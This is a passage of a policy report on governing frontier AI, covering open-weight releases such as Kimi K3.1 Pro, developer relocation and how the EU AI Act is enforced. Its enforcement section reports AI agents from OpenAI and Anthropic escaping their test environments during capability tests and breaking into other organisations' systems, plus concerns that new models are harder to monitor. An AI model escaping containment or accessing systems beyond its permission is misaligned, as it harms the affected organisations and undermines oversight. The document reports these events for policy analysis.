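Governments can still act at a few points, of which hosting platforms are the easiest to find. Most people get open models from Hugging Face or GitHub, both American companies, and CEPS wants Europe to give such platforms legal duties. An order to remove a model would stop casual users and respectable businesses, but not anyone willing to use a file-sharing network or a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

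Cloud services are a better place to intervene when the model is very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip has, so most users will rent a computer or pay a company that hosts the model. Those companies can check their customers and cut them off. Moonshot has some control over hosting companies too, because TechInformed reports that the licence for the earlier Kimi K3 required certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. But criminals can ignore a licence, and the cost of computing will not deter many of them. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

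That leaves the developer, before release, as the only party that can still decide what everyone else will have. American law does little to regulate developers at this stage, even at home. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not so far cover open models. Export regulations generally exempt technology that its owner has published.

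### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that its model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

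*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent.

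The failure rate doubled, but the model is still very good at this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test, so the new training added far more ability than the filtering removed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that even K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though on average it reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

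Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to what is already public, so it allows Moonshot to publish almost any ability once American companies have sold it for a while. The pace of American releases therefore partly determines what a Chinese company thinks it can responsibly give away.

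### Whether developers could move abroad

A company can change its address in weeks. Moving a frontier developer is much harder, and American authority would follow many of the parts.

| What would move | What it would take | American control that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | New incorporation abroad | Tax rules that usually still treat the company as American if its old shareholders keep 80 percent |
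| Staff | Visas, and people willing to go | Licences for sharing controlled technology with foreign persons |
| Model weights | Copying files | An export licence, if the Commerce Department controls the model |
| Chips | New data centres, or space in someone else's | Export licences, including for many chips made abroad with American technology |
| Capital | Foreign investors or a foreign buyer | Security review of foreign takeovers; limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
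| Contracts | New cloud leases, and customers who accept the move | American rules on anything sold in the United States |

Chips are the main obstacle to relocation. Europe's AI data centres are too small to replace the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses. The Gulf states are building large sites, but with American chips that need American licences. A company could move its people and keep renting computers in Indiana or Tennessee, but its training would still take place on American territory. Founders who start a new company abroad have no weights to export and no shareholders to take with them, but they still need the chips.

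Developers have threatened to leave places more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving the EU would have meant giving up a market, which is easier than relocating the company. In August 2024 OpenAI warned in a letter that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The lighter SB 53 became law instead, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. No frontier developer appears to have left the United States because of AI regulation.

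This is weak evidence about stricter rules, since SB 53 requires little that the companies were not already doing. A threat to relocate can also work without any company moving, if legislators believe the threat and weaken a bill in response.

The clearest case of an AI company changing countries is Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry opened a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. Manus was not a frontier developer, but the Chinese government still tried to assert control over it after it had moved.

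### The argument that foreign competition makes regulation futile

Opponents of American rules often argue that the rules would only give China the lead. This argument has four steps and is much stronger against some rules than others.

1. *Safety rules slow American developers.* Some barely do. Writing and publishing a safety framework takes staff time, but it need not delay a model. A review before release costs more. The 90 days of government access in the May draft of the executive order would have used up nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, if developers had waited that long to release. The 30 days in the signed version would take about a third. Even then, the developer can go on training its next model during the review, so it loses sales more than it loses ground in research.

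2. *Foreign developers will soon match whatever the Americans hold back.* On the evidence above, they probably will match any given ability within a year. But their speed is partly borrowed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers on a large scale. Nobody outside can train on the answers of a model that its developer keeps in-house. If American companies released more slowly, some of their followers would slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

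3. *Nobody will restrain the foreign developers.* This is too strong. Beijing already requires a check before public launch, it has proposed export controls on hacking tools, and Moonshot gave up some capability before its release. It is still fair to say that Chinese restraint on the most dangerous abilities is thin. Making it firmer would take an agreement between the two governments, or a decision in Beijing that such models threaten China as well.

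4. *The harm will therefore happen anyway, and the rule achieves nothing.* Delay has some value even if the harm is certain. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. CEPS adds that this helps only the defenders who get access, and that Anthropic's early partners for Mythos included companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Other harms do not depend on foreign models at all. If an American developer's agents break into real systems during a test, or thieves steal its weights, a rule on testing or security could have prevented the damage whatever Moonshot had published that month.

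## How the EU AI Act applies to foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers on the same terms, because its rules on models cover any company that sells models in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules, has had the power to demand documents, examine models and require changes, and the Commission can impose fines. By early December the AI Office had sent questions to more than thirty companies but had not fined anyone or ordered a model off the market.

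### Who the Act covers

Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. "Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. Supplying a model free of charge counts as placing it on the market. So does offering it through an online interface or as a download, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). An American company that lets customers in Madrid send requests to a model hosted in Indiana is therefore covered, even if it owns nothing in Europe.

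A broader rule applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. A system can come under the Act if people in the EU use its output, even if nobody sells it there. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a picture generated in the United States, India or China that someone shares on social media in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. The output rule does not extend to models, so a developer that keeps a model out of Europe altogether mostly avoids the duties described below.

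Before selling a general-purpose model in the EU, a foreign provider must appoint a representative there, who keeps its documents available and answers to the AI Office. This gives the Commission a contact within the EU. The Act does not apply to models used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

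The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel.

This power to designate models matters because training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Slaughter and May point to "student" models, which acquire many of a larger model's abilities by training on its answers. The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model, so a capable student could fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. A specialised model for finding software flaws or designing proteins could also fall outside the systemic-risk group, which includes only general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but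 extending the rules to specialised models would take an amendment to the Act.

### What providers must do

| Kind of model | Duties of the provider |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; give information to companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| A model with systemic risk (Article 55), in addition | Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and the computers that hold it |

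These duties have been binding since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, unless the model has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that providers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Like the American state laws, the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It also does not require a licence to release a model. Unlike SB 53, Article 55 directly requires providers to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

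### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The articles are short, and phrases such as "assess and mitigate" leave much open. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It is voluntary. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

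A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework setting out how it will identify risks and at what point it would consider them unacceptable. For each model, it then analyses four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and adds safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the AI Office a report on this work by the time it places the model on the market.

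The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the Act if they sell general-purpose models in Europe.

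Signing the Code gives a company a better relationship with the regulator, but not immunity from enforcement. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and told non-signatories to expect more requests for more detailed information. Slaughter and May point out that, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still act against a company that followed it fully.

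### The AI Office's powers

| Article | Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several rounds of requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | None |
| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The powers are meant to escalate. If a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Office can require the company to reduce the risk. It can talk to the company before taking either step, and the Commission can make promises from those talks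 binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by changing their behaviour.

The largest possible fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at over €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same limit for a company that refuses information or access. Christoph gives a limit of 1 percent for those offences, but that figure comes from Article 99 and applies to companies that mislead national authorities. A regulation on how to run evaluations and fine proceedings came into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company can see the file, reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, and challenge a fine before the EU's courts.

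Withdrawal is the strongest of these measures, but it covers only the EU market. Unlike the June order against Fable, it would leave the model on sale in the United States and Asia. It would also deprive European hospitals and companies of a tool they rely on, which makes the threat harder for the Commission to carry out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The incidents that have dominated enforcement happened before the AI Office had its powers. During capability tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's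 breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The officials were in a better position to know, but they did not say how far in advance the companies had told them.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty providers. Some dealt with the safety of the most advanced models, and others with copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The recipients therefore far outnumber the frontier developers.

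The safety questions covered security, testing by outsiders and how companies monitor a model after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October, which explains why some reports put the start of enforcement in August and others in October.

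In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the same monitoring problem.

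The Commission's public language had become tougher by then. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

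Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even if it opens the cases quickly, a decision may be far off. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025.

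### Whether the Act covers internal deployment and testing

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to it. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

The wording of the articles favours the developers. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Act regulates what companies supply to other people, and a company has not yet supplied a model that is still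 in its Californian laboratory.

Recital 97 complicates this. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next product might well not qualify for this exemption. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but then repeats the exemption for research and development before a model goes on the market. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override what an article plainly says.

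The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this some support, because the risks that providers must assess include those that come from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that is going to pass the threshold also supports it, because that duty can apply before training has finished. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code also accepted that their commitments cover development, though the code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers.

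How strong the Commission's case is depends on what the developer does with the model.

- *The developer already sells the model in the EU and also uses it internally.* The duties apply. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market.
- *The developer intends to sell the model in the EU later.* Once it does, the AI Office can ask what risks the company assessed during training and internal use. Its power to intervene before the sale is much less certain.
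- *The developer never offers the model in the EU.* The Commission would have to rely mainly on the word "always" in recital 97. It would have a better argument if the company's staff in, say, Dublin used the model, because the Act treats a company's own use of an AI system in the EU as putting that system into service. The company could avoid the problem by limiting access to staff elsewhere.

The summer's incidents turned this into a practical dispute, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce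 the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but Scannell's reading fits the text better. Supplying a model means offering it to somebody, and neither company offered anything to the organisations its agents broke into. EU competition law can cover conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, but the AI Act's rules on models depend on placing them on the market. The official's position is also narrower than what the Commission told Soares in September. If the AI Office stays out of the testing phase until something escapes, it can do little to prevent an accident, though it can impose penalties afterwards.

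The Commission has two other ways to make its case. One applies if any of the models was already on the EU market at the time, because the exemption for testing before release would not cover that model. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models went on the EU market, but The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. The Commission declined to answer when journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU.

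The other argument, described by Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would be the company's poor assessment of its own risks, whether or not anyone had supplied the escaped agent to a customer. This argument works best if the company already had duties under Article 55 for that model or a closely related one. The companies could also object that the incidents came before 2 August, when the power to fine took effect, although the duties had taken effect a year earlier.

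The Commission has already treated the Act as applying to at least one test. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an earlier escape, in May, and a report can be required only if the Act covers the event. No court has ruled on any of this, and a formal investigation that ended in a fine would probably lead to the first ruling.

### What weakens enforcement

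The AI Office has few people for the job. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The number was about the same in late September, after the incidents. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Christoph adds that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, so money would not solve the problem immediately. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement fell short of what he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

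A small office has to rely on what companies tell it. The developer measures its own computing power, runs most of the tests, writes the risk report and decides whether an event was serious enough to report. The missing report on the May incident shows how this can fail. In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Scientific Panel had already warned that many incidents may go unreported.

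The AI Office can get around some of this by using its power to evaluate models, but a company can change models faster than a regulator can finish a case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators specify in advance what they might require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

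The EU has also been amending the Act while starting to enforce it. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education and migration, to 2 December 2027, and the rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, but it affects frontier developers indirectly. It made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which adds work for the same small staff. It also showed companies that the EU will delay parts of the Act under pressure.

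Some of that pressure came from Washington, which cannot pre-empt a European law but can make enforcement costly.

- In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. Ten days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.
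- In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. This is the clearest case of American pressure aimed at the rules for general-purpose models.
- In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs, and restrictions on exports of American chips, against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.
- In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.
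- In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming Mistral among them. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the bloc's digital laws, from entering the country.

Most of these threats concerned taxes and online platforms, and their effect on the AI Act is hard to separate from that of other pressures. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and many governments feared that the Act would hold back their own industries. The Commission published the Code three months after the American letter, and the AI Office got its powers on the date set in the original law. But the Commission must now decide whether to open cases against two of the most prominent American companies, knowing that a fine on a third led to sanctions against a former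 commissioner within weeks. In September the New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given that doing so could hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

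## Whether European rules change AI models sold elsewhere

The European Commission can order changes only to models on the EU market. European rules will help people elsewhere only if developers apply them in every country or other governments copy them. Scholars call both kinds of spread the Brussels effect. European law has delayed the release of some models in Europe, but there appears to be no documented case of the AI Act changing a frontier model worldwide.

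### How European rules spread

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the theory in *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014). In what she calls the de facto form, a company that must meet a strict European standard finds it cheaper to make one product for all its customers, so it follows the European rule even in countries that have no such rule. Bradford's examples include American cosmetics and the soft plastic toys that used to come with McDonald's meals. In the de jure form, other governments pass similar laws. Companies that already bear the cost of a European rule sometimes lobby for such laws at home so that their domestic rivals will bear it too.

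The best-known case is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) recounts that companies such as Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide, and that the GDPR inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes such cases from extraterritorial application, where EU law binds a foreign company. An American developer that follows the AI Act for its customers in Madrid is only obeying a law that covers it. If the developer also gives customers in Chicago or Nairobi the same safeguards, the Act has had an effect outside Europe.

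### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a government can set rules for the world in this way only if five conditions hold. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others.

To change products sold elsewhere, a government needs a market that companies are unwilling to lose. The EU has about 450 million consumers. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) thinks the effect is weaker for AI than it was for social media and online shopping, but accepts that the size of the European market matters just as much for AI as it did for them.

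It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the authority and skill to apply the rules. The AI Office has the authority but few staff to use it.

The rules must be strict and the government must be willing to keep them strict, and the EU's record on this is mixed. The regulation that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to apply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) had predicted that large American companies with high-risk systems would be particularly likely to apply the Act worldwide. The postponement did not change the duties for frontier models, but Crum points out that much of the Act is procedural, so a developer can comply without meeting any fixed standard of safety.

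Bradford's theory works best for rules that protect consumers, who stay where they are, and poorly for rules on capital, which investors can move elsewhere. The AI Act's duties depend on sales in Europe, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters or data centres, but it can keep a model out of Europe. Bradford wrote that companies can rarely afford to give up the EU market, but an AI developer can delay one model's European release for a few months while selling its others there.

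The last condition is that companies cannot easily split their product by market. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says this condition matters most to the theory and gives several reasons why splitting may fail. Sometimes the law prevents it. For example, two global companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. The technology can also prevent it, as when engineers build privacy into a product's basic design. In other cases a company could make two versions, but doing so would cost too much. A company may also worry about its reputation if customers elsewhere learn that it protects Europeans better.

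Bradford assumed in 2014 that foreign governments could do little to resist the EU's power. The Trump administration's tariff threats seriously challenge that assumption. But she also expected the strongest check on that power to come from inside the EU, and the postponement of the rules for high-risk AI fits that prediction.

### Whether a developer can make a separate European version

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about how easily a developer can split an AI model by market. Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI differs from data protection in this respect. To satisfy the GDPR, companies had to rebuild their databases and consent systems, and after that they had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers whatever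 their own law requires. Running two levels of paperwork is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda had argued the opposite in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa. In Iradukunda's view, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice affect the whole model, and customising a model for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it.

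Whether European rules change AI models sold elsewhere depends on the measure. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples of measures, which act at quite different points.

| Measure | Where it acts | How a developer could limit it to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Training | Train a second model |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests | The trained model | Keep and test two versions |
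| Filtering what users send and receive | Software around the model | Switch the filter on by country |
| Giving access only to vetted users at first | Sales | Apply the limit to European accounts |

Iradukunda is right about the first row and probably about much of the second. Christoph's argument fits the other two, although the measures in those rows involve more than documents. Because the Code lists the measures as examples, a developer that wants to keep Europe separate can favour those that are easy to switch on by country. Security against theft is harder to separate, because protecting a model's weights for Europeans also protects them for Americans who use the same model.

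Developers might also reuse the documents they prepare for European regulators in other countries, if one set costs less than several. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, gives the hypothetical example of a compliance team preparing a developer's first report for the AI Office. If the Office required a standard summary of which version the evaluators tested, what access they had and what methods they used, regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could use it too. Without a required format, the team might end up preparing five different packages. A common format would give other governments better evidence about a model, but it would not by itself make the model safer.

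### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, including $3 billion from the EU. At a 50 percent margin, its EU profit is $1.5 billion. A separate version that meets the EU's rules would cost $400 million a year. Applying the rules to a single worldwide model would cost $100 million in a first case and $1 billion in a second. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million.

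| Choice | EU profit left if worldwide compliance costs $100 million | EU profit left if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Make a separate EU version | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Ignore the rules and pay the largest fine each year | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Leave the EU | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first case the developer complies everywhere, and customers in every country get the European safeguards. In the second it sells a separate version in Europe, and only Europeans get them. The developer chooses a separate version when complying worldwide would cost more than the $400 million needed to make one. The size of the European market affects only whether the developer stays in Europe at all. In this example, it would leave only if every way of staying cost more than $1.5 billion.

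If a $600 million fine is certain, paying it is the best choice only when complying everywhere and making a separate version for Europe would each cost more than that. If the developer thinks the chance of a fine is one in two, the expected cost is $300 million, which is less than the cost of a separate version. When complying everywhere costs $100 million, ignoring the rules has a lower expected cost only if the chance of a fine is below one in six. Paying the fine would not allow the developer to keep breaking the rules, and if the Commission then withdrew the model from the market, the developer would also lose the rest of its European profit.

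The developer could also release the model later in Europe than elsewhere. A 71-day delay would cost it at most about $290 million if it sold nothing there in the meantime, and much less if Europeans kept paying for the previous model. That may cost less than delaying the release everywhere until lawyers and engineers finish the work needed for Europe.

### Models that reached Europe late

Late releases are the best-documented response to European rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States.

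The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases in the data. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language, which leaves three unexplained. The figure of 56 is uncertain because companies do not always give their real reasons in public, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation.

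Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text models. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

Meta was the most reluctant of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. Europeans could not use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through its web app for 71 days while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, although programmers in Europe got access at the same time as Americans. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025, after launching elsewhere in late 2024.

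GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Delays were also becoming rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no developer held back a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still wants policymakers to consider delayed access when designing AI rules. The Commission has proposed loosening some of the data rules. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the proposal would let AI developers cite a "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for using personal data.

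The study shows that developers can release a model on different dates in different markets, which is evidence against a strong Brussels effect. But it was not designed to detect the effect. If a developer had changed a model for every market to satisfy European law, then released it on the same day in Paris and New York, GovAI would have recorded it as an ordinary release.

### Whether a developer has changed its practice worldwide

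The best evidence of a de facto effect would be a statement or internal documents from a developer showing that it changed a model or a safety practice worldwide because of EU law. No such evidence about the AI Act appears to be public, but enforcement began only four months ago, and companies rarely explain why they trained a model as they did.

European rules are most likely to change models sold elsewhere through outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the Code an "emerging driver of greater consistency" because it requires signatories to have their models examined by independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones. If a test done for the AI Office reveals a flaw in a model used worldwide, the developer may fix it for everyone. But Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign the Code, and some American companies were already using outside evaluators.

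Companies have also influenced the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading developers had already promised or were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, two years before the Code called for one. If a European rule only describes what a company already does, the company's compliance doesn't show that the rule changed anything, though the rule could still make the practice harder to drop later.

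Before enforcement began, some large developers did not comply with the Act even in Europe. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that some had released only a paragraph or two instead of the required summary of their training data. This is roughly what the worked example predicts when the chance of a fine is zero.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he proposed resembles EU law, which Amodei did not mention. Amodei may have taken the ideas from the EU or reached them independently.

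### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for a Brussels effect among a much wider group of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those citing the AI Act, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The foundation calls the effect "visible, significant", though not yet broad.

The 47 percent is a share of only about 205 companies, because 13 percent of the sample has a formal framework for governing AI and 53 percent of those companies mention the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is 3 percent of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96, or 35 percent, are American.

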